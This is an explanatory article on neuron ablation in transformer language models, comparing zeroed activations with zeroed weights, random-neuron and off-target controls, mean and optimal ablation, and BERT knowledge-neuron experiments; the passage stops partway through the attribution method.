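# Ablating neurons to test whether they store knowledge: zeroed activations, zeroed weights and random-neuron controls

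## Neurons, facts and the logic of removing a part

Neuron ablation is a method for finding out what the neurons in a language model do. Researchers switch off some of the neurons, ask the model a question it could answer before, and measure how much worse it does. This resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, in which scientists damage a piece of brain tissue and see what the animal can no longer do. But a neuron in a language model is only a number inside a program, so an experimenter can switch off exactly one and restore it afterwards.

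Since 2021, much of this work has tested whether a particular handful of neurons stores a particular fact, such as the capital of Ireland. Experimenters either set the neurons' outputs to zero while the model runs (activation zeroing) or set their weights to zero in the stored model (weight nullification). Careful experimenters then do the same to randomly chosen neurons. What the result means depends a great deal on that comparison, and also on what a neuron normally contributes.

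### Inside a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), which processes each position separately.

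Neither layer overwrites the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described each layer as reading from a shared channel, the residual stream, and adding its result back in. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after block i as

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the output of the attention layer and mᵢ that of the MLP layer. Because the outputs simply add up, whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until some later layer cancels it. Remove something from an early block and every later block receives a slightly different input.

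The neurons in question live in the MLP layer. Call the vector that the layer reads x. Each neuron j has a set of incoming weights kⱼ, a vector as long as x, and the product x·kⱼ is a score for how well the two match. A simple function f turns the score into the neuron's activation, hⱼ = f(x·kⱼ). One common choice of f replaces every negative score with zero. The neuron then multiplies its outgoing weights vⱼ, also called its value vector, by that activation, and the layer adds up the results. Leaving out a constant term,

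y = Σⱼ hⱼvⱼ

Many newer models compute the activation with a second set of incoming weights gⱼ that acts as a gate. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) gives hⱼ as the product of x·gⱼ and a smooth function of x·kⱼ. The sum for y has the same form with or without a gate, so switching off neuron j always removes one term, hⱼvⱼ, from y at this point in the model.

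The idea that such a term might carry a fact comes from one reading of the formula. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated a neuron's incoming weights as a key that detects a pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights as the value that a match retrieves. They tested this on a 16-block model with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer. For 160 randomly sampled neurons, they collected the 25 stretches of training text that produced the highest activations and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the thirteenth block, for example, responded to text ending in a range of times, like "between 3 pm and 7".

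The evidence about values was weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the model's output matrix to find the next word it scored highest, then compared that word with the one that actually followed in the neuron's top example. In the upper layers, the words matched up to about 3.5% of the time. This is far above the 0.0004% expected from guessing, but far below what a memory would achieve if it returned the right answer whenever the key matched.

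They also found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, which is hundreds of them. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked next word was not the top-ranked word of any individual neuron in it. These findings fit poorly with the idea that a single neuron stores a fact. The formula lets an experimenter separate the neurons' contributions cleanly, but it doesn't guarantee that each contribution means anything on its own.

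### Asking the model for a fact

To ablate neurons for a fact, researchers need a way to tell whether the model has the fact. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses a test from earlier work on what language models know. A fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). The test is a query with the object missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank, and the experimenter records the probability for Dublin. Dai, Dong and colleagues used BERT-base, a blank-filling model with 12 blocks and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, or 36,864 neurons in all. They searched these for "knowledge neurons", the few that an attribution method identifies as raising the probability of a given answer.

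After the ablation the experimenter asks again. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, define the usual measure, the probability drop, as

(probability before − probability after) / probability before

Suppose the probability of Dublin falls by 25%, from 0.60 to 0.45. The model still answers Dublin as long as no other word has risen above 0.45, so an experimenter who only counted right answers would record no change. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) ran into this problem with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that got 99.5% of a word-copying task right and 0% of an arithmetic task. Accuracy on arithmetic could not fall any further, and on copying the probability of the right answer could fall a good deal without changing any answers. Huang instead used the logarithm of the right answer's probability, which still changed on both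 tasks.

### Four claims that an ablation may support

If the probability of "Dublin" does fall, a researcher might conclude that the neurons affect the answer, that the model can't produce the answer without them, that they are specific to this fact, or that they store it. These are very different claims, but researchers quite easily move from one to another in their papers.

A part of a jukebox can affect a song, be necessary for it, or even serve that song alone, without storing it. Unplugging one of the two loudspeakers makes the song quieter but doesn't stop it. Removing the fuse stops the song, along with every other song in the machine. With the fuse back in place, cutting the wire behind the song's button stops only that song, but the music is stored on the record, which is still in its slot.

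Ablation can show that a part affects a behaviour without showing that the behaviour needs it. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), counts a part as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the part is removed. A drop of 25% does not meet that standard. A part is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour alone. Ablation does not test sufficiency, so researchers instead copy the part's activation from a run that contains the relevant information into one that lacks it. Even if ablating a part removes the answer completely, other parts may also be necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about ablation in general. An ablation result supports a claim about what the intervention did on the prompts tested, but does not yet show that one location is responsible.

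A neuron that is needed for one fact may also serve others. Arora and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and varied one neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value. On most of the questions, they could make the model's top answer change from the capital to the state. The neuron therefore looks much more like one for naming capitals than one for Austin, though someone who had tested only the Dallas question could have concluded the latter.

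Evidence that a neuron serves one fact and not others is weak if only a few others were tested. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip from an old Atari games console and removed its transistors one at a time, checking after each removal whether three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped just one game, so by the logic of ablation the chip had Donkey Kong transistors. But these transistors actually carried out simple operations such as addition, which one game happened to depend on and the other two did not.

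Storage is the hardest claim to establish, because a model can fail to give a fact that it still has. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this happens in intact models. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete it when given the Wikipedia passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly. An ablated model that misses a question may therefore still hold the fact, since the ablated neurons could have helped retrieve the fact without storing it.

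The psychologist Richard Gregory raised an older version of this worry in an interview for Web of Stories. He pointed out that a radio may howl when someone takes a part out, but this does not make the part a howl suppressor. Removing a part shows how everything that remains behaves without it. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also object to the word "knowledge". The method that finds neurons for facts also finds neurons for singular and plural, and they think that MLP layers hold patterns of word use that fall short of knowledge.

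A null result is also ambiguous. If two groups of neurons each store the same fact, ablating one group may not change the model's output, even though that group did store the fact.

### Two kinds of comparison

If removing some neurons lowers the probability of the right answer, that alone is weak evidence that they stored the fact, because removing any part of a working network may impair it. The experimenter also needs to know how removing other neurons would affect that probability, and how removing the same neurons affects the network's answers about other facts.

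A random-neuron control compares ablating the target neurons with ablating randomly chosen ones. It is a matched control if the random neurons resemble the targets in number, layer or some other respect. An off-target control compares the effect on the target fact with the effect on other facts. If ablating the target neurons has a larger effect than ablating random ones, the targets matter more than most neurons, which supports the claims that they affect recall of the fact and are needed for it. Only the off-target control helps show whether they serve that fact in particular, and neither control can establish that they store it.

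Removing a set of parts can harm a behaviour far more than removing random parts does, yet give little evidence that the set is specific to that behaviour. Huang picked the five attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) that mattered most for copying words in GPT-2 small. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for random heads, and none of 1,000 random draws did as much damage. Huang then compared the harm to copying with the harm to arithmetic. Removing the chosen heads harmed copying more, but about 8% of random draws showed at least as large a difference, and in a larger rerun about 27% did. These heads clearly affect copying, but the evidence that they are specific to it is weak.

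Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found the same split on a larger scale, with six tasks and five models. When they removed whole attention heads and whole MLP layers, removing the parts a task relied on hurt performance more, for most tasks, than removing a random set of the same size and make-up. But removing the parts that *another* task relied on hurt performance nearly as much, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one method of choosing parts and 5.4 under another. With single neurons, removing a task's own neurons hurt performance far more than removing another task's. However, these neurons varied from example to example, and those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the set for a typical example.

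### Is the neuron the right unit?

Testing for stored knowledge by ablating neurons assumes that a neuron is a sensible unit to remove. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Chen and colleagues argue that this makes them poor units for studying facts. They prefer to study features. A separately trained network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts these by re-expressing the model's activations as a larger set of numbers, few of which are active at once. In Google's Gemma-2 models, ablating features of the residual stream produced a probability drop of about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the drop from ablating neurons.

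That comparison somewhat favors features. The residual stream contains the output of every earlier layer, so a feature there can hold more than an MLP neuron could. Features are also not physical parts of the model, so to remove one, the experimenter replaces the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus that feature. Reconstructions are imperfect, and unless the experimenter corrects for the error, some of the damage may come from the swap. Ye and colleagues tested an autoencoder on the MLP output of a middle layer in Gemma-2 2B, and it captured about 70% of the variance. On most of their measures of interpretability, neurons came close to features or matched them.

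Arora and colleagues went further and found neurons about as sparse as features, meaning that a similarly small number accounts for a behaviour. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the layer's output y, which already mix the contributions of all the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations hⱼ instead, with a better method for choosing among them, and needed only about 200 neurons to account for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. This result concerns grammar, whereas Chen and colleagues tested facts, so the two are not directly comparable. Neurons are probably a better unit than they seemed in early 2025, at least for ablation, where the experimenter can remove one without putting a reconstruction in its place.

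## Setting activations to zero and setting weights to zero: when they are the same test

Zeroing a neuron's activation and zeroing its weights usually give exactly the same outputs when the aim is to remove the whole neuron, and a few lines of algebra show when. For some other purposes, they are different experiments. Both have the problem that zero may be a very unusual value for that neuron.

### Why the outputs match

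The MLP layer's output is y = Σⱼ hⱼvⱼ. At token position t, neuron j has activation hⱼ(t) and adds hⱼ(t)vⱼ to the residual stream.

Activation zeroing replaces hⱼ(t) with 0 at every position, so the neuron's term becomes 0·vⱼ = 0. Setting the outgoing weights vⱼ to zero leaves the activation unchanged, and the term becomes hⱼ(t)·0 = 0. Both remove only hⱼ(t)vⱼ from the layer's output.

From there on, the two altered models compute the same values. An activation reaches the rest of the model only through the neuron's outgoing weights, so every later layer receives the same vectors in both cases and computes the same result. This is true for any value of hⱼ(t), so it holds for every input. It also holds for a set of neurons spread over several layers, because removing early neurons changes what later neurons compute in the same way under both operations.

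In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) searched three models for neurons that become more active as a text becomes more like a story. They ablated these neurons by multiplying the layer's activations by a list of ones and zeros. They point out that each zero removes the contribution of one row of the outgoing weight matrix, just as setting that row to zero would.

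The incoming weights are a different matter. The simple formula hⱼ = f(x·kⱼ) leaves out a bias, a fixed number bⱼ that many models, GPT-2 and BERT among them, add to the score. With the bias, the activation is

hⱼ = f(x·kⱼ + bⱼ)

If the experimenter sets kⱼ to zero but keeps the bias, the activation becomes hⱼ = f(bⱼ), which doesn't depend on the text. The neuron therefore no longer carries information, but it may still write the same vector f(bⱼ)vⱼ at every position of every text.

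Whether f(bⱼ) is zero depends on f. ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, gives zero whenever the bias is zero or negative. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that dips to about −0.17 for moderately negative scores and is zero only when the score is zero. Setting the bias to zero along with the incoming weights removes the neuron under either function.

Models of the Llama and Gemma families have gated MLP layers without biases, where

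hⱼ = f(x·kⱼ) × (x·gⱼ)

and f(0) = 0. The neuron's contribution is therefore a product of three factors, one for each set of weights: f(x·kⱼ), x·gⱼ and vⱼ. If any one of the three sets is zero, the whole product is zero. So in these models it makes no difference to the output which set the experimenter clears. (The names can mislead here. The code for Llama models calls the matrix inside f the "gate", the other incoming matrix "up" and the outgoing one "down".) This depends on f(0) being zero. Some older gated layers used the sigmoid function, for which f(0) = ½, and there, clearing kⱼ would still let half of x·gⱼ through.

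### A worked example

For example, a neuron might have incoming weights (1, 1), a bias of 0.5, ReLU as its activation function, and outgoing weights (2, 0). For the input (1, 2), the score is 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5. ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged, so the activation is 3.5 and the contribution is 3.5 × (2, 0) = (7, 0). For the input (−3, 1), the score is −1.5, so the activation is 0 and the neuron contributes nothing.

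| What the experimenter sets to zero | Contribution for input (1, 2) | Contribution for input (−3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (7, 0) | (0, 0) |
| The activation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| The outgoing weights | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| The incoming weights only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| The incoming weights and the bias | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Clearing only the incoming weights leaves a contribution of (1, 0) for the first input, a seventh of the original. The edited neuron also contributes (1, 0) for the second input, where the intact neuron contributed nothing. If the model's answer to the second input then changes, an experimenter could easily conclude that the neuron had been helping with that input, even though it was inactive there before the edit.

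With a bias of −0.5 the problem disappears. ReLU turns −0.5 into 0, and clearing the incoming weights removes the neuron completely.

### Position, permanence and partial edits

The equivalence assumes that the experimenter zeroes the activation at every token position. Weights are shared across positions, so a weight edit applies to all of them, but an experimenter can zero an activation at only some positions.

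Zeroing a neuron's activation at only one token can miss its effect at other tokens. In "The capital of Ireland is", a neuron might add something to the vector at "Ireland" that a later attention layer carries forward to "is". If the experimenter zeroes the neuron only at the last token, it still makes that addition at "Ireland", and the model may answer as before. This shows only that the neuron doesn't matter at the last token. Similarly, when the model generates text, an edited weight affects every new token, whereas activation zeroing affects only the positions where the experimenter keeps applying it.

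Liu and colleagues zeroed their neurons at every position except the first. The first token is often an "attention sink", a position that receives a great deal of attention whatever the text says, and changing its activations could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to stories. Editing the weights affects every position and can't exclude the first token, so their intervention is close to weight nullification but not identical.

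The operations also differ in how long they last. Zeroing an activation affects only the current run, while a weight edit stays in the stored model and affects every later question until someone restores the old weights. This is only a matter of convenience when measuring what a neuron does, but it matters for deleting something from the model, and Dai and colleagues edited weights when they tried to erase whole relations from BERT.

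If a model is trained further after such an edit, it can matter which weights the editor cleared, even where the choice made no difference to the output. In a bias-free gated layer, gradient descent (the usual training method) adjusts each of a neuron's three sets of weights by an amount that depends on the product of the factors the other two sets contribute. If only the outgoing weights are zero, the other two factors are intact, so training can rebuild the outgoing weights. Clearing at least two sets prevents this, because all three products are then zero and training adjusts none of the sets.

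Finally, a weight edit can remove part of a neuron. In the worked example, zeroing only the first incoming weight lowers the score for the input (1, 2) from 3.5 to 2.5, and the contribution from (7, 0) to (5, 0). The neuron's activation no longer depends on the first coordinate of the residual stream but still depends on the second. Zeroing the activation can't do this, because the activation is a single number that already combines all the neuron's inputs. It is hard to say what such a partial edit tests, though, since a single coordinate of the residual stream rarely means much.

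### There is no stored connection between two MLP neurons

Neurons in the same MLP layer do not feed into one another. Neurons in different MLP layers can influence each other, but only through the residual stream, so there is no direct weight between two neurons that an experimenter could set to zero.

Suppose neuron i sits in an early layer and neuron j in a later one. Neuron i adds hᵢvᵢ to the stream. Neuron j takes the product of the stream with its incoming weights kⱼ, so its score changes by

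hᵢ × (vᵢ·kⱼ)

The dot product vᵢ·kⱼ acts as a connection strength from neuron i to neuron j. If vᵢ = (2, 0) and kⱼ = (1, 1), the strength is 2, so an activation of 3.5 in neuron i raises neuron j's score by 7. The model stores the two vectors but not their dot product.

This has to be true, because BERT-base has about 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers but only about 110 million parameters.

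The two layers don't have to be adjacent, because neuron i's output stays in the stream. The formula is complicated in a real model because most transformers rescale the stream before a layer reads it, by an amount that depends on everything in the stream, so the effective strength varies from text to text. Neuron i can also influence neuron j indirectly, by changing the output of the layers between them.

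This makes a single connection hard to cut. Setting vᵢ to zero cuts neuron i off from every later part of the model, and setting kⱼ to zero cuts neuron j off from every earlier part. A subtler edit changes kⱼ from (1, 1) to (0, 1), so that vᵢ·kⱼ becomes 0, but neuron j then ignores the first coordinate whichever part of the model wrote to it. To cut only the one connection, the experimenter has to intervene while the model runs and subtract hᵢ(vᵢ·kⱼ) from neuron j's score, while every other neuron still receives hᵢvᵢ. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) does something similar for whole attention heads and MLP layers, changing what one part receives from another without changing what the other recipients get. A claim about "connection weights" between neurons, such as the one in the 2025 work on degenerate knowledge neurons, is therefore hard to interpret without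 knowing which stored numbers the researchers changed.

### Zero is one choice among several

So far, removing a neuron has meant setting its contribution to zero. Zero is still a value that the model computes with, and another value could take its place. Li and Janson compare four main options for this value.

Zero ablation puts in 0. Mean ablation puts in the part's average value over some set of inputs. Resample ablation puts in the value that the part had on another input, drawn at random. Optimal ablation, their own proposal, puts in whichever constant does the least damage:

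a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the intact model's output for input X, M(X, a) is its output with the part fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E is the average over the inputs of the task. No formula gives the best a, so Li and Janson start with a at the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

In all four cases the replacement doesn't depend on the current input, so it can't carry information about that input. The same is true when the experimenter zeroes a neuron's incoming weights but keeps its bias, which fixes the activation at f(bⱼ). Mean ablation can also be done by editing weights. If the neuron's mean activation is mⱼ, the experimenter adds the vector mⱼvⱼ to the constant term of the layer's output and then sets vⱼ to zero. The choice of constant therefore matters more than whether the experimenter imposes it through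 activations or weights.

### Harm that is not lost information

Li and Janson separate two ways that replacing a value can make a model worse. The first is deletion, which removes the information the old value carried about the input. This is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. The second, which they call spoofing, comes from the new value. It may lead later layers to treat the input as if it were a different one, or it may combine with the rest of the stream into something that never occurred in training, with unpredictable results.

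Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, and its outgoing weights are (2, 0). It can convey information about a text only by varying within that range, which moves the first coordinate of the stream by at most 0.4 in either direction. Fixing the activation at 5 removes only this variation, whereas fixing it at 0 also lowers the first coordinate by about 10 at every token. All the later weights were trained with that contribution present, so the model may break down completely even though the neuron carried almost no information about the text.

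*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, makes the same point by writing a component's output as its average plus its variation around that average. Mean ablation removes only the variation, while zero ablation removes both.

Real models contain extreme cases of this. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few values in the residual stream that vary little for their size. Setting them to zero raised perplexity enormously, but setting them to their average did not harm the models. The rest of the model relies on these values as fixed settings, so a test that only zeroed them would suggest that they store more knowledge than any other values in the model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) points out that this evidence came mainly from two LLaMA-2 models, so it may not hold for every model. These values are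 in the residual stream and are not MLP activations, but research on "keystone" neurons, whose removal breaks a whole model, has set those neurons to their mean values to check whether they also act as fixed settings.

Optimal ablation gives a way to estimate how much of the damage from an ordinary ablation is spoofing. No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average than the constant a*. This holds even for a random replacement, because its expected harm is an average over the constants it might turn out to be, and that average can't be lower than the harm from the best of them. Any harm beyond that of a* can't come from lost information, because a* carries no information about the input either.

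Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2 small on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They ablated attention heads and whole MLP layers one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing.

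The methods also ranked the parts differently. As a benchmark, Li and Janson gave each part the value it would have had on the same sentence with other names, which removes the relevant information and disturbs little else. The ranking from optimal ablation agreed best with this benchmark, at a rank correlation of 0.907 (1 would be perfect agreement). Mean and resample ablation reached about 0.83, and zero ablation reached 0.590.

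This was a small model from 2019 on a single narrow task, and a whole layer writes far more into the stream than one neuron does, so the proportions for MLP neurons could be quite different. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the size of the drop after zeroing a part as a measure of how much information that part held.

The replacement value can even affect how spread out a fact appears to be. Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 XL with causal tracing, in which the experimenter corrupts the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restores the normal output of one part of the model, and measures how much of the right answer's probability comes back. Earlier researchers had corrupted the subject by adding random noise. With noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability, and groups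 near the middle of the model recovered 7.0% on average. With an optimal constant instead, the best group recovered 42.6% and the middle groups averaged 1.7%, so the noise had made recall of the fact look more evenly distributed across layers than it was.

### Removing half the neurons at random

Li and Janson ablated one part at a time and could compute the best constant for each. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, used a cruder method that shows the effect of the replacement value clearly. They picked neurons at random, in steps of 10% until none were left, and replaced their activations in different ways. The ablated neurons carried the same information whichever value replaced them, so differences between the methods must come mostly from the replacement values.

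They tested replacing each neuron's activation with zero, its mean, a resampled value, or its most common value, which they call its peak. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens, and text that a model had generated. For the text models, which included OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, they measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right.

| Replacement | Mistral 7B, 50% ablated | Mistral 7B, 90% ablated | OPT 1.3B, 90% ablated |
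|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1% | 60.1% | 55.1% |
| Most common value | 51.3% | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 10.8% | 12.6% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 9.5% | 11.1% |
| Resampled, best of three sources | 27.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

With half of its neurons fixed at their most common values, Mistral still predicted about half of all tokens correctly. Its accuracy was only 17.9% with values resampled from generated text, the worst source for this model. The results differed by 33 percentage points, though the model had lost the same information in both cases. Resampling gives each neuron a realistic value, but here the values together represented a different text.

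Setting activations to zero did nearly as well as setting them to their mean. Most of the neurons in this experiment had activations spread symmetrically around zero, so zero, the mean and the most common value were nearly the same. But these neurons were inside attention heads, and Pochinkov and colleagues chose them partly because MLP neurons don't behave this way. An MLP neuron with ReLU never has a negative activation, so its mean activation is positive unless it never fires.

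This probably makes zero a better choice for many MLP neurons than its reputation suggests. Going by the counts from Geva and colleagues, at least half of a layer's neurons are already at zero on a typical input. A ReLU neuron that fires on one token in ten is at zero on the other nine, while its mean might be a value it hardly ever takes. The argument is weaker for the smooth functions in newer models, where an inactive neuron sits near zero but rarely exactly on it. It fails for a neuron that is always on, like the one that stays between 4.8 and 5.2. When an experimenter zeroes hundreds of neurons at once, the combination may never have occurred before, even if each value is ordinary for its neuron.

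### When researchers preferred zero

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tried both zero and mean ablation and chose zero. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models based on GPT-2 and the small SmolLM2 models, some to reward helpful answers, some to reward harmless ones, and some to reward both. They ablated the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation and tested whether the models still scored the better of two answers higher.

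They chose zero because its results were more stable. Across training runs of the same model, they reported a variance between 3.27 and 42.69 under mean ablation and between 0.06 and 4.63 under zero ablation.

A model that has lost all relevant information should choose correctly between two answers about 50% of the time. Zero ablation left accuracy between 48% and 68%, as expected if the model had lost some or all of that information. Under mean ablation, one SmolLM2 model fell from about 69% to 7%. Choosing the wrong answer that reliably requires some information about which answer is better, so lost information can't explain the result. Either the mean values pushed the scores in the wrong direction, or the model gave the two answers equal scores and the test counted ties as errors.

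The gate may explain part of this. Tanwar and Atanasova define a neuron's activation as f(x·kⱼ) alone, before the multiplication by x·gⱼ. In a gated model, a neuron whose f(x·kⱼ) is fixed at its mean still contributes an amount that varies with x·gⱼ. Fixing f(x·kⱼ) at zero removes the contribution whatever the value of x·gⱼ. But the gate can't be the whole explanation, because results also varied a great deal in the GPT-2 models, which have no gate.

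*Thinking Sparks!* also chose zero ablation, but for a different reason: the practical versions of mean ablation often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the model is sensitive to losing those heads completely, not as a measure of what they normally do. That seems a sensible way to read most zero-ablation results.

Consistency is an advantage, but a method can give the same misleading answer every time. In 2026, an independent experimenter nearly published such an answer while looking for the attention head behind a feature in Gemma-2 2B that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Zeroing one head in the layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, while the next largest reported cut was 19%, so one head seemed to be driving the feature. Fixing that head at its mean output instead raised the activation by 7%.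 Under mean ablation, no head changed the activation by more than about 14%, and the head with the largest effect had made almost no difference when zeroed. This was one feature in one layer of one model, but the comparison is easy to repeat elsewhere, and anyone who finds a single crucial part by zeroing should probably check it with mean ablation.

### When zero and the mean agree

In other cases, the choice between zero and mean ablation hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, while ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested factual recall in GPT-2 small, and both methods ranked the first block's MLP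 layer highest of 24 components.

Li and Subramani repeated their whole study with mean ablation. For sets of single MLP neurons, the damage from mean ablation correlated with the damage from zero ablation at 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they had chosen the neurons. Under mean ablation, the neurons looked about as necessary but somewhat more specific to their own task. With one way of choosing neurons, ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's neurons under zero ablation, and by 36.1 points more under mean ablation. With the other way, the difference rose from 26.8 to 30.7 points.

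Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, show when to expect similar results from the two methods. In seven models, they ablated the 1% of units that responded most to each of 67 points of English grammar. (Their units are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.) In five of the models, the average activation was very close to zero, and the damage from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988. In GPT-2 XL, where averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. A neuron's mean activation is easy to check in advance. If it is near zero, the two methods are nearly the same intervention; otherwise, their results may differ.

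Their random controls did much more damage under mean ablation than under zero ablation. Under zero ablation, the chosen units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average and random units by 1.68%, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. Under mean ablation, the figures were 7.88% and 5.82%, a ratio of only 1.4 to 1. The chosen units therefore looked much less important under mean ablation, although the damage from ablating them barely changed. The kind of mean may be partly to blame. By their description, they computed one average over all units in all layers, which could be an odd value for any particular unit. Even so, the result shows that a random-neuron control doesn't automatically cancel out spoofing. It would do so only if the replacement value were about equally unusual for the random neurons and the targets.

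An experimenter could also replace a weight with an average weight instead of zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared the two on a small Gemma-3 model, replacing 75% or 100% of the weights in various matrices. The average over a whole matrix was tiny compared with the weights it replaced, and it changed the model's outputs by almost the same amount as zeros did. Averages over single rows or columns gave slightly larger differences. So zero is a fairly typical value for a weight, but that doesn't make it a typical value for a neuron's output. Zeroing a neuron's outgoing weights has the same effect as zeroing its activation, so if zero is a bad value for the activation, the weight edit has the same problem.

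### Which inputs to average over

Any replacement value other than zero has to be computed from a set of inputs, and in a test of a single fact, the choice of inputs can determine the result.

Suppose a neuron helps a model to answer "Dublin". If an experimenter averages its activation over ten wordings of a question about the capital of Ireland, the average is roughly the value that the neuron always has on such questions. Replacing the activation with that average changes almost nothing, so the neuron seems irrelevant. Optimal ablation, which uses the least damaging constant instead, fails even more badly here. If the right answer to every question is "Dublin", that constant may well be one that pushes the model towards "Dublin", so the neuron still contributes to the answer after ablation.

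The inputs therefore have to include other facts. Averaging over questions about the capitals of many countries removes what the neuron contributes for Ireland but keeps what it contributes to naming capitals in general. Averaging over ordinary text removes most of both. Li and Subramani averaged over altered versions of a task's own prompts, separately for each token position, which preserves whatever a neuron does for every prompt of that type. All three are reasonable experiments, but a neuron that helps with capitals in general could pass one and fail another. Zero ablation doesn't require choosing texts, which is a large part of its appeal. Anyone who uses the mean needs to report which texts it came from.

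## Knowledge neurons in BERT: the first experiments

Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neuron" in April 2021. The final version of their paper, from March 2022, has larger experiments and different comparisons. Both versions report three tests on BERT-base. The first zeroes neurons' activations to see whether the probability of a fact falls, the second overwrites outgoing weights to erase a whole relation, and the third changes outgoing weights to replace one answer with another. BERT-base dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. But later studies adopted the paper's method for choosing neurons, so they share its weaknesses.

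### Finding the neurons

The facts came from PARAREL, a dataset in which experts worded each of 38 relations in several ways, such as "X is produced by Y" and "X is a product of Y". Dai and colleagues kept the 34 relations with at least four wordings, and the final version covers 27,738 facts.

For each wording of each fact, they scored every MLP neuron by how much it contributed to the right answer. They adapted integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) that was designed to divide the credit for a network's output among its inputs.

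A simpler method would use the gradient, which is the slope of the output as one input changes slightly. But the slope can be zero at the actual input even if the input matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x would get a score of 0, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. Integrated gradients instead takes the average slope on the way from a baseline to the actual value and multiplies it by the distance. With a baseline of 0, the average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1.

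Dai and colleagues applied this to neurons' activations, with zero as the baseline. Let h̄ⱼ be neuron j's actual activation, and let P(h) be the probability of the right answer when neuron j's activation is fixed at h. As printed, the score is

Attr(j) = h̄ⱼ × ∫₀¹ P′(αh̄ⱼ) dα

where P′ is the slope of P. They approximated the integral with 20 steps.

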